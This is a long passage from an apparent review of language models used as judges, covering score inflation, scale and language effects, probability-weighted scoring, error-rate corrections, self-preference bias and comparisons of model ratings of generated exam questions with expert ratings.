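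The digits on the scale are one influence on scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same rating either way. Each judge also repeated the normal rating, to measure how often its scores changed without the reversal. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time but matched it only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Agreement dropped in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five sets of texts.

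The digits therefore affect the scores, but they may not cause the ceiling, because a drop in agreement doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. A preference for certain numbers can even pull scores away from the top, as when GPT-5-mini favored 7.0 on a scale that ended at 7.2.

The other influence is language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) had models rate the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a scale of 1 to 5, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. With Qwen3-32B, the gap reached 1.28 points on one set of safety-related answers. A teacher who had the same exam rated in Hindi and French might wrongly conclude that the Hindi version was better.

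It is less clear why the less common languages get higher scores. Zhou and colleagues suspected that a model scores more leniently when it is less certain what good text looks like. They tested this on reward models, which developers train to output a score and then use to train chatbots. Languages whose text was more surprising to the models did get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But within a single language, more surprising chat answers tended to get lower scores, and language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for surprise, so uncertainty seems to be at most part of the explanation.

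### Judges that avoid the top

Not all model judges are lenient. In an audit of essay scoring, only one of twelve was. Some judges also avoid the top of the scale.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Clock Drawing Test, a screen for cognitive impairment in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models scored 597 drawings, about 100 for each level. GPT-5 often scored the best drawings too low and the worst too high. Of the 100 drawings that deserved a 5, it gave only 22 a 5 and gave 60 a 4. Of the 97 that deserved a 0, it gave 57 a 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern more strongly.

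Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, since an error at the end of a scale can only go inwards. But GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings, compared with 25.6% for an image model trained on clinicians' scores, so the limits of the scale don't fully explain GPT-5's errors.

Zhang and colleagues think GPT-5 can recognise a perfect drawing but is reluctant to give extreme scores. They point out that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, but that seems to me better evidence for the opposite view.

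GPT-5 gave slightly fewer 5s to the drawings worth a 5 than to those worth a 4, so it may not have been able to tell the two groups apart. With only a general tendency to avoid 5s, it would still have given more of them to the drawings worth a 5.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models avoid extreme scores because human raters do, and training on human preferences may pass the habit on, but they don't test this. Preference training would then explain both why some judges give mostly top scores and why others avoid them. Without a comparison of the same model's scores before and after that training, it is a weak explanation of either.

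Stronger models may be stricter raters. Across the 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers*, those whose answers got higher scores from the others tended to give lower scores themselves, with a correlation of −0.685. Margalit and colleagues warn against concluding from only 12 models that better models are harsher judges. Excluding self-ratings also explains a little of the correlation, because the strongest model never grades the strongest answers, its own, and so gives a slightly lower average score.

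The same judge can also bunch its scores on one criterion and not on another. In the audit of the dental hygiene coach, two judges' scores bunched at the top for relevance but not for correctness. The coach's answers may really have been relevant more often than they were correct. General leniency can't explain the difference.

### Reading the probabilities behind the score

One remedy is to get more information from the same judge. G-Eval does this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge assigns 95% probability to a 5 and 5% to a 4 for one question, and 60% to a 5, 30% to a 4 and 10% to a 3 for another. Its most likely reply is "5" for both questions, but the weighted scores are 4.95 and 4.50.

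Girrbach and colleagues tested this method and two others. In the second, the score is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the text is good. The third uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) just before the judge writes a score. The probe learns from examples of good and bad answers, and the judge stays unchanged.

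The table shows how often each method gave the better answer in a pair the higher score, averaged over ten test sets. Ties in the written scores were broken at random, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
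| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% | 71% | 80% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 80% | not tested |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighting helped three judges by 4 to 6 points and hurt the other four. Using the probability of "yes" helped all three Qwen models and Phi-4, but not the others. Prometheus, which was specially trained as a judge, failed at both because it didn't follow the new prompts. Probes helped all three judges that Girrbach and colleagues tried them on. Anyone using these methods therefore has to check which one suits their model.

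Random tie-breaking complicates the comparison because it makes the written scores look more accurate than they are. A judge that ties half the pairs, gets 40% right and gets 10% wrong ends up at 65%. The methods also differ in how much reasoning came first, since the judges wrote feedback before their written scores but gave the other two kinds of reply immediately.

The gains were smaller when the task was to match graded ratings from people or GPT-4. For Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1, the average correlation was about 0.6 with either written or weighted scores. The probability of "yes" usually did worse, because it was mostly close to 0 or 1 and so didn't separate good answers from excellent ones. Probes also did worse, and they need access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to ordinary users.

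### Why a finer score may not be a better one

Decimal places can only show differences that the judge has detected. In one version of the coat question, the second price change is 25% and the answer key is wrong. If the judge hasn't done the arithmetic, it may give this version a weighted score of 4.96 and the correct version 4.95, which breaks the tie but ranks the flawed version higher.

Girrbach and colleagues' own figures show this happening with a longer scale. InternLM2.5 tied 69% of the pairs on the five-point scale and only 34% on the ten-point scale. But correct orderings rose by 17.4 percentage points and wrong ones by 17.8, so it ordered the newly separated pairs about as accurately as random guessing would. Llama 70B did better, with correct orderings up 11.1 points and wrong ones up 4.3. For all twelve judges, the longer scale reduced ties and increased wrong orderings.

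Girrbach and colleagues note that stretching and shifting decimal scores doesn't change their order, and say that doing so solves the problem of scores that are too high. Rescaling makes the scores look more spread out, but it takes human ratings or some other reference standard to tell whether a 4.6 should count as a pass.

One type of probe used answers from strong models as good examples and answers from weak models as bad ones. Such a probe might learn to recognise a strong model's style, so it could give a high score to a well-written question with a wrong answer key.

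### Changing the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on each of three scales. Average human and model scores agreed best on the scale of 0 to 5 and worst on the scale of 0 to 10, with 0 to 100 in between. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the shorter scale didn't force coarser scores. The result therefore concerns the range of numbers and doesn't contradict the finding that more steps reduce ties. It may not hold for every task, since each of the six sources supplied only 25 items and the best scale varied between sources.

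Another option is to rate each text on both a normal and a reversed scale and average the two. In their scale-reversal experiment, Kim and colleagues found that averaging improved the rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but by at most 0.04, and it requires twice as many ratings.

### Giving the judge something to compare

If most text looks good in isolation, comparing texts in pairs is the natural remedy, though their order still affects newer judges' verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed 32%.

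Comparisons don't measure the level of quality, and the language experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much that can matter. One reward model ranked the two answers to a prompt correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same score cutoff for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A teacher can use comparisons to pick the best 20 of 100 questions, but discarding every broken question requires a standard that doesn't depend on the other questions in the set.

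Scored examples can supply such a standard. Zhang and colleagues added 30 clock drawings to the prompt, five for each score. GPT-5 then gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings that deserved one, up from 22%, and its average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points. The improvement at the bottom of the scale was small, from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical terms from the prompt, in case they made the model cautious, cut the share of correct 5s to 5%. It is uncertain whether examples would help as much with exam questions, where attempts to tune the prompt have failed.

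A reference answer helps when there is something definite to check. In the small maths test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had its own solution to refer to. The reversed scale also affected most judges less when they checked a summary's consistency with its source than when they rated its coherence or relevance. For an exam question, a worked solution can reveal a wrong answer key, but it can't show whether students will find the distractors tempting.

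### More judges, or a corrected total

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across repeated runs of the same Qwen3 model, so a majority vote among them added very little. The correlation was lower for MiniMax models, at 0.66 to 0.71.

A vote among different models can also preserve a leniency that they share. In the study of code feedback, a majority vote of the 14 judges flagged only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then let any four judges veto a piece of feedback. This raised the share to only 30.9%, though 95.5% of the valid feedback still passed. Choosing four as the threshold also required human labels.

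If the aim is to estimate how many items are sound, rather than which ones, one can correct the total for the judge's known error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring those rates on a sample with human labels. In the terms used here, the correction is:

share of sound items = (pass rate + sensitivity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Judge B, from the earlier example, passed 75 of the 100 questions, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.875. The formula gives 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, the true share. Jain and colleagues used a related method that estimated the error rates of all 14 judges together. With human labels for five models' feedback, it estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto.

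The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new items as on the labelled sample. A change of language could break that assumption. Zhou and colleagues found that adjusting separately for each language removed about 61% of the gap in acceptance rates on average, and that texts mixing two languages could get the wrong adjustment.

Judge A passes everything, so the formula gives 0 / 0. Its pass rate would be 100% whether 80 of the questions were sound or none were, so no correction can recover the true share of sound questions from its scores.

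## What changes when the judge wrote the text

Correcting a judge's totals requires knowing its error rates, and rates measured on text by other writers may not apply to text the judge wrote. A model that catches 90% of the wrong answer keys in a teacher's questions may catch a much smaller share in its own.

Suppose a model scores its own questions higher than a teacher's. Its questions may be better. The model may also show self-preference, favouring its own text over equally good text by others, or have a blind spot that affects both its writing and its checking. Leniency alone can't explain the difference, because a lenient judge would also score the teacher's questions high.

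Blind spots are easy to mistake for self-preference. Suppose a model wrongly treats a 20% price cut and a 20% rise as cancelling out. It writes a question about a coat whose price is cut by 20% and then raised by 20%, and marks "the same price" as the correct answer. When it checks the question later, it repeats the mistake and accepts that answer. It would do the same if a teacher had written the question, so it isn't favouring its own work. Current models are unlikely to get this sum wrong, but the same thing could happen with an outdated medical guideline.

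### Two judges, two authors

Letting two models rate each other's work separates some of these explanations. In this invented example, models X and Y each write a set of questions and then rate both sets:

| | X's questions | Y's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Judge Y | 4.5 | 4.7 |

Assume that each average is the sum of the quality of the questions, the leniency of the judge, and a bonus *s* that both judges give their own work. Leniency cancels out within a row, because the same judge gave both scores. If *d* is the quality of X's questions minus the quality of Y's, the rows give two equations:

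d + s = 4.8 − 4.6 = 0.2

d − s = 4.5 − 4.7 = −0.2

Adding the two equations gives d = 0, so the two sets are equally good. Subtracting them gives s = 0.2, the self-preference. Without self-preference, X would give both sets 4.6 and Y would give both 4.5, so X is more lenient by 0.1.

The result assumes that both judges give themselves the same bonus. If X gave itself 0.4 and Y gave itself nothing, the same four averages would mean that Y's questions were better by 0.2. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of quality other than the scores. Blind spots also distort the result. If both models accept the same wrong answer keys, both sets of questions look better than they are. If X misses only its own wrong keys, and Y catches them, X's blind spot looks like self-preference.

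If all four averages are 5, nothing can be estimated. On a longer scale, the judges might have given 5.4, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.3, which are the original averages plus 0.6. The self-preference would still be 0.2, but a scale that stops at 5 turns all four scores into 5, and the equations then give zero for everything. They would also give zero for self-preference if the judges had none.

An's study of SAT-style questions allows a rough version of this calculation. On average, Gemini rated its own questions 0.21 points higher than GPT-5-nano did, and rated GPT-5-nano's questions 0.16 to 0.21 points higher. Half the difference between these gaps is the self-preference, at most about 0.03 points. But most of the scores were already 5s, which left little room for self-preference to raise them.

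### Early evidence, and an outside reference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used a similar crossed design. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, and each model then chose the better of two summaries, one of them its own. If two judges agree on quality and neither favours itself, the probabilities they give their own summaries should add up to 1. For example, if the first judge gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better, the second should give its own 30%. For each pair of models, the sum was above 1.

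The models also had to say which summary they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but noted that the correlation doesn't prove it. They also tested the models with each summary labelled with its author. Swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of the two sets of articles, but made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2.

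A sum above 1 could also arise if the two models disagree about what makes a good summary and each writes the kind it prefers. Each would then choose its own summaries even if it couldn't recognise them as its own.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added an outside reference called the gold judgement, in which three other models voted on which of two answers was better. The paper measured a judge's self-preference as the share of wins the judge gave its own answers, minus the share those answers won under the gold judgement.

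Whether a model seems to favour its own answers can depend on which judgement is used for comparison. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so Qwen seemed to favour itself. But Qwen won 54.5% under the gold judgement, which suggests that it slightly underrated its own answers. This 2.2-point difference is too small to settle the matter, because the gold and human win rates differed by three percentage points in a separate check on 100 pairs. The gold judgement and the human annotators picked the same winner in 74 of those pairs.

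A more serious weakness is that poor judging can look like self-preference. A judge that picks winners at random chooses its own answers half the time. If those answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, its self-preference score is 40 percentage points, even though it has no preference for them. The smallest model that Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7.

### How often a judge passes its own mistakes

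Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a judge's errors on its own text with its errors on other models' text. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged all the answers against yes-or-no criteria. On two of the three benchmarks, a program could check every verdict. One of these two was LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems in which each criterion was whether the code passed a particular test.

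Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that the text had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed them:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that passes every failure, whoever wrote the text, also gets a 1. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. The table shows four of the twelve:

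| Judge | Overall accuracy | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 30% | 17% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 78% | 58% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52% | 51% | 1.03 |

GPT-5 could be 97% accurate and still have a ratio of 20 because its own code rarely failed. That code failed 337 of 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged that it had passed 128 of those 337. GPT-5 gave about 68,000 verdicts on the code of all twelve models, so those 128 errors lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

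The ratio is also large because GPT-5 missed so few of the other models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick missed twice as large a share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, but its ratio is only 1.34 because it also missed most of the other models' failures. Both shares therefore matter when choosing a judge.

GPT-5's sensitivity to faults was about 98% on unrelated models' code and 62% on its own. The correction for known error rates would therefore be badly wrong if it used the sensitivity measured on other models' code, because it would greatly underestimate how many faults GPT-5 misses in its own.

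Some of this gap exists because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to find. About 65% of its failed tests were on programs that the twelve judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for the much weaker Gemma 3 4B. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. These figures are imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 3.1 to 12.8), and two programs can fail the same test because of different mistakes, one much easier to spot than the other. Still, a ratio of about 5 is a better guide to GPT-5's self-preference than 20.

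IFEval, the other benchmark with checkable criteria, tests whether a model follows instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be clear evidence. GPT-5 failed only 32 of the criteria and, as judge, marked 7 of those as met, which is too few to conclude much from.

Results for medical advice were more mixed. People wrote HealthBench's criteria, and many of the criteria are subjective, such as whether a reply communicates well. No program can check these, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five model judges as the reference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so it was stricter with its own replies than with others'.

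Self-preference could still change a ranking. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Communication criteria seemed especially prone to self-preference, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The largest ratios were for code, so objective criteria don't protect against it.

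### What a panel of judges can fix

Replacing one judge with a vote reduces the author's influence. When five judges from different model families, including GPT-5, voted on GPT-5's code, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18. It also fell for three of the other four judges. On IFEval, none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance.

The remaining ratio of 4.18 probably isn't all due to self-preference, since GPT-5 had only one of the panel's five votes. The same panel's ratio for Gemma 3 27B's code was 0.41, meaning it missed a smaller share of Gemma's failures than of other models'. The likely reason for the difference is that Gemma's mistakes are easier to spot than GPT-5's.

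As in the vote on code feedback, the judges shared some errors, and all five tended to pass some of the same failures. The code of all twelve models had failed certain tests, so every "pass" on those tests was wrong. The judges' verdicts on these tests agreed more often than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 (0.31 on the equivalent IFEval criteria).

A judge from the same developer as the model being judged is a poor substitute for a varied panel. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6.0 for its own code and 9.0 for GPT-5's. It was even more lenient towards GPT-5, perhaps again because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to find.

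### Swapping in another model's bad answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the self-preference in earlier studies was just poor judging. They repeated four earlier experiments in which a model chose between its own answer and another model's, and kept only the cases in which the judge's own answer was worse. Their method has three steps:

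1. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own bad answer over a better one.
2. Replace the judge's answer with a bad answer by a different model. This answer must also lose to the same better answer.
3. Subtract the probability that the judge votes for the replacement.

If a judge gives its own bad answer 40% and the other model's bad answer 35%, its self-preference is 5 percentage points. The other 35 points are ordinary error, because the judge would make the same mistake about the other model's answer.

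The method confirms that a guessing judge can look biased. On everyday requests, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own worse answers a 49.8% chance of winning and other models' worse answers practically the same chance. Roytburg and colleagues took these answers from data released by Chen and colleagues, who had given the model a self-preference score of 41.7.

Measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6% in this test, leaving 10.4%, although the abstract could be read as saying that 89.6% survived. The figure matches a plain average over 50 results, each for one judge on one set of tasks. It leaves out four results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on news summaries, where both preferred other models' bad summaries to their own. The average includes several falls of more than 100%, which can happen when the judge prefers the replacement.

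The 51% figure is the share of results (28 of 54) in which a judge's preference for its own bad answer was still statistically significant after the subtraction. These results are called "examples" in the abstract, but each one covers a judge on a set of tasks, not an individual answer.

The fall of 89.6% is so large partly because the original figures counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference, even if the judge was guessing. The remaining self-preference was sometimes large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI systems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

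The method also changes which models look most biased. Using the gold judgement, Chen and colleagues found that larger models favoured themselves less, with Qwen2.5-14B scoring only 2.1. With the subtraction, the trend on the same requests runs the other way: −0.2 for the 0.5B model, 9.2 for the 14B model and 11.9 for the 32B model. Small models vote for their own bad answers because they can't tell them from good ones. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favour their own answers. (The two measures aren't on the same scale, since the subtraction covers only questions where the judge's answer lost.)

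The replacement answer may not be equally bad, since we know only that both lost to the same better answer. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise. This suggests that a shared mistaken belief doesn't explain all of the remaining preference. For open-ended tasks, other models decided which answer was worse, and they may have been wrong.

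The two studies are compatible. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's errors on its own text with its errors on other models' text, so a judge that is equally error-prone on both gets a ratio of 1. Roytburg and colleagues added a similar comparison to older experiments that lacked one. Both found that many judges show little or no self-preference, but some of the stronger ones clearly favour their own text. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test GPT-5, so it is unknown how much of its preference would remain under their method. The nearest evidence is its ratio of 5.5 on tests that both it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed.

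### Recognition, style and possible remedies

If judges favour text because they recognise it, self-preference should be stronger for the text they recognise. Pombal and colleagues found this pattern on code for nine freely downloadable judges. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for programs it wrote but did not recognise. On IFEval the ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09.

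Recognition is a limited explanation, though. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) notes that most models do little better than chance when picking the author from many candidates. Its experiments did not control for length or correctness, so a model that seemed to recognise its own text may have been responding to longer or more accurate answers.

A model may prefer its own text because the style is familiar, even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style. Self-preference in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained as a chatbot, then fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Rewriting exam questions to reduce this bias is risky, because new wording can change a question's difficulty or make its answer key wrong.

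Another option is to have judges compare answers on one dimension at a time, such as accuracy or clarity. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. They measured self-preference on pairs of answers they treated as equal in quality because the answers' average scores from two other models were within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. However, the two models' scores for the same answer were that close on only 48% of the answers, so some of the pairs may have differed in quality.

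More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval when GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned for longer. In the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, reasoning step by step reduced self-preference in some cases but tended to increase it for Qwen models.

### Missing the same thing twice

A model's blind spots can mislead it even when it judges text it didn't write. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports an experiment in which a large model compared two answers by a smaller one, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The experiment covered only cases where the answer written with feedback should have won. The large model chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could improve its own answer unaided, but only 72.2% of the time on questions where it needed the user's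 feedback to do so.

The large model wasn't judging its own text, so self-preference can't directly explain the difference. The model may be worse at judging answers that it couldn't improve itself. But those questions may also be harder for any judge, and testing this would require giving the same pairs to an unrelated one.

With such a blind spot, self-evaluation is least useful for the most important errors in exam questions. A model can easily remove a duplicated option that it left in by accident. But if the answer key is wrong because the model itself gets the question wrong, checking again may just confirm the mistake and, if the model takes its own test, earn it a point.

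### Is judging easier than writing?

Self-evaluation would make sense if models were better at judging answers than at producing them. People often find it easier to spot a good solution than to think of one. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was also true of language models. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then picked the best. If it was good at judging, its choice should have scored higher than a random pick from the same answers.

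In 54 of 56 experiments, the answer a model picked from its own answers was not significantly better than a random one. For example, Llama-3 70B was right on 77.7% of maths problems with a random answer and 78.8% with the one it picked. On trivia questions, Llama-2 7B did worse with its own pick, falling from 37.1% to 20.2%. The models may still have had some ability to judge, because even a perfect judge can't improve the result when all of a model's answers to a question are wrong. The models are also old by now.

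Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, asked two models questions about a passage that contained everything needed to answer them, so gaps in the models' knowledge mattered less. Each model then judged its own answers. On three of four benchmarks, each model was right more often when answering than when judging. The exception was MuSiQue, where the answer requires combining several facts.

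A judge that accepted every answer, like Judge A, would be right exactly as often as the model had answered correctly. These judges were right less often than that, so although they might have caught some wrong answers, they must have rejected even more correct ones. This assumes that judging accuracy is the share of verdicts that were correct.

Bandyopadhyay also examined *attention*, which determines how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. When judging, the models gave the passage three to five times less attention than when answering, and they gave hardly any to the answer they were supposed to check. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences a verdict. But if the pattern is real, telling the judge to find the relevant sentence first might help.

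For simple facts, judging an answer does seem to be easier than producing one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. When they were later trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer sooner than the ability to confirm it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap on real share prices and basketball scores from years with less coverage on the web.

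These findings are compatible because the wrong answers had different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong names, and they point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". In self-evaluation, the wrong answers are ones plausible enough for the model to have written. The type of task also matters, because recognising a name may take only a faint memory of it, while checking an answer against a passage means working through the passage again.

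Davidson and colleagues also found that when they changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A model could therefore write a question with an up-to-date key, include the old answer as a distractor, and later accept either option as correct.

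## Model ratings of questions compared with expert ratings

A model that can check answers may still be poor at rating questions. Several researchers have tested this by having models and experts rate the same questions. The results depend heavily on the rating criteria and on the model.

### Questions about the experts' own research

In *Savaal*, Noorbakhsh, Chandler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about 21 PhD dissertations and 50 conference papers, and asked the people who wrote those documents to rate the questions. The questions came from two systems. The simpler one, Direct, gave GPT-4o the whole document and asked for questions. The other, Savaal, had GPT-4o list the document's main ideas, then retrieved passages about each idea and had GPT-4o write questions from those passages.

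Each expert rated ten questions from each system without knowing which was which. The 76 experts produced 1,520 sets of ratings. (The paper counts these as 1,520 questions, but five of the conference papers had two raters each, so there were about 1,420 different questions.)

The experts used a four-point scale, from "disagree" to "agree", to say whether each question was clear, made them think, and had good answer options. They also said whether they would use the question in a graduate-level quiz. GPT-4o, which had written the questions, also rated them from 1 to 4.

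The experts found over 90% of the questions clear, but they had other complaints. These are the shares of dissertation questions that they rated negatively:

| Complaint | Savaal | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test understanding | 11.9% | 29.0% |
| Poor answer options | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Unusable in a quiz | 21.4% | 32.9% |

The two systems were closer on the shorter conference papers. The experts said that 10.9% of Savaal's questions and 16.7% of Direct's did not test understanding, though one passage of the Savaal paper swaps these two figures. The experts judged 13.8% of Savaal's questions and 15.3% of Direct's unusable.

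GPT-4o, acting as judge, rarely gave a dissertation question a negative rating for understanding or usability. For understanding, it gave the top score to 28.6% of Savaal's questions and 14.3% of Direct's, ranking Savaal above Direct as the experts did. Most of the other questions must have received a 3, so the scores clustered just below the top of the scale.

GPT-4o was much stricter than the experts about answer options, rating them positively for only 9.6% of Savaal's questions and 19% of Direct's, while the experts did so for 71% and 61%. It also preferred Direct's options, while the experts preferred Savaal's. Self-preference can't explain this disagreement, because GPT-4o wrote both sets of questions. A single correction for leniency wouldn't fix the ratings, because GPT-4o was too generous on the other two criteria and too strict on this one.

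The judge's harsher ratings probably come partly from a difference in instructions. The experts' form defined good options as "At most one option is easy to eliminate", while the judge's rubric reserved a 4 for questions where it was challenging to eliminate any wrong option. A question with two tempting distractors and one that is easy to eliminate could fully meet the experts' definition but lose a point with the judge. But the judge used the same rubric for both systems, so the difference in wording doesn't explain why it reversed the experts' ranking of them. The reversal may not be a stable preference, since GPT-4o rated Savaal's options higher than Direct's on questions about 48 other papers.

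Noorbakhsh and colleagues tried to bring the judge's ratings closer to the experts' by rewriting its prompt, partly with DSPy, a tool that searches for better prompts automatically. The correlation between the two sets of ratings didn't improve.

They also tried to improve the questions by having a model make the wrong options harder to eliminate. Experts who looked at 100 of the revised questions didn't favour them, because the new options were often ambiguous or also correct. A judge that rewards options for being hard to eliminate could easily miss this problem, since a second correct option is very hard to eliminate.

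Raters who judge questions one at a time cannot see some faults in the set as a whole. GPT-4o made B the right answer to 73.3% of the questions in a set of 1,000, before Noorbakhsh and colleagues shuffled the options. Without the shuffling, a student could have scored well by always choosing B, even if each question deserved a rating of 4.

The experts' ratings were not very consistent either. On the five papers with two raters, the rank correlation between the raters ranged from 0.04 to 0.32, with the highest value for whether Savaal's questions tested understanding. Reducing the scale to agree or disagree raised the highest correlation to 0.76, but the correlation for the quality of Savaal's options was −0.18. Five pairs of raters are too few for precise estimates, but a judge could not have matched both raters when they disagreed.

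### One expert and four models

Kim, Khalil and Shin (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, tested 18 AI-generated items for seventh and eighth graders. Each item had a passage, a question and ten statements as answer options. One expert in critical thinking and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini) used the same guidelines to rate each part as 1 (discard), 2 (revise) or 3 (use with few or no changes).

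The standard deviation of o3-mini's ratings for the answer options was zero. *STAIR-AIG* (2025), a companion paper by Kim, Li and colleagues, an overlapping team, gives the counts for what appear to be the same 18 questions. It reports that o3-mini passed all 180 options, while the expert passed 130, wanted changes to 46 and rejected 4. For overall quality, the expert marked two questions to discard, ten to revise and six to use. None of the models marked any to discard, and o3-mini marked 15 to use.

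The counts only partly support both papers' description of the models as lenient. GPT-4o rejected 28 of the answer options, seven times as many as the expert. When rating the wording of the questions, o1-mini gave two 1s, twelve 2s and four 3s, the same counts as the expert. Matching counts don't show that the two agreed about particular questions, because they could have rejected different ones.

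The gap was much wider on six fill-in-the-blank questions that appear only in *STAIR-AIG*. The expert rejected four of the six passages and 10 of the 36 answer options, while the models rejected none. The expert, GPT-4.5-preview and o3-mini all gave the wording of every question the top rating, which was reasonable because all six used the same question format. However, o1-mini passed the wording of only one question and rated the other five as needing changes.

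The expert's written comments are more useful than the scores. They describe several flaws that Kim, Khalil and Shin say the models tended to overlook:

- scientific jargon that was vague or too hard for the pupils;
- answers that were too easy to see, including one that appeared word for word in the passage;
- a subject presented in a one-sidedly positive light, and concepts that vary between cultures.

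The expert also thought that some questions came close to testing reading comprehension instead of critical thinking.

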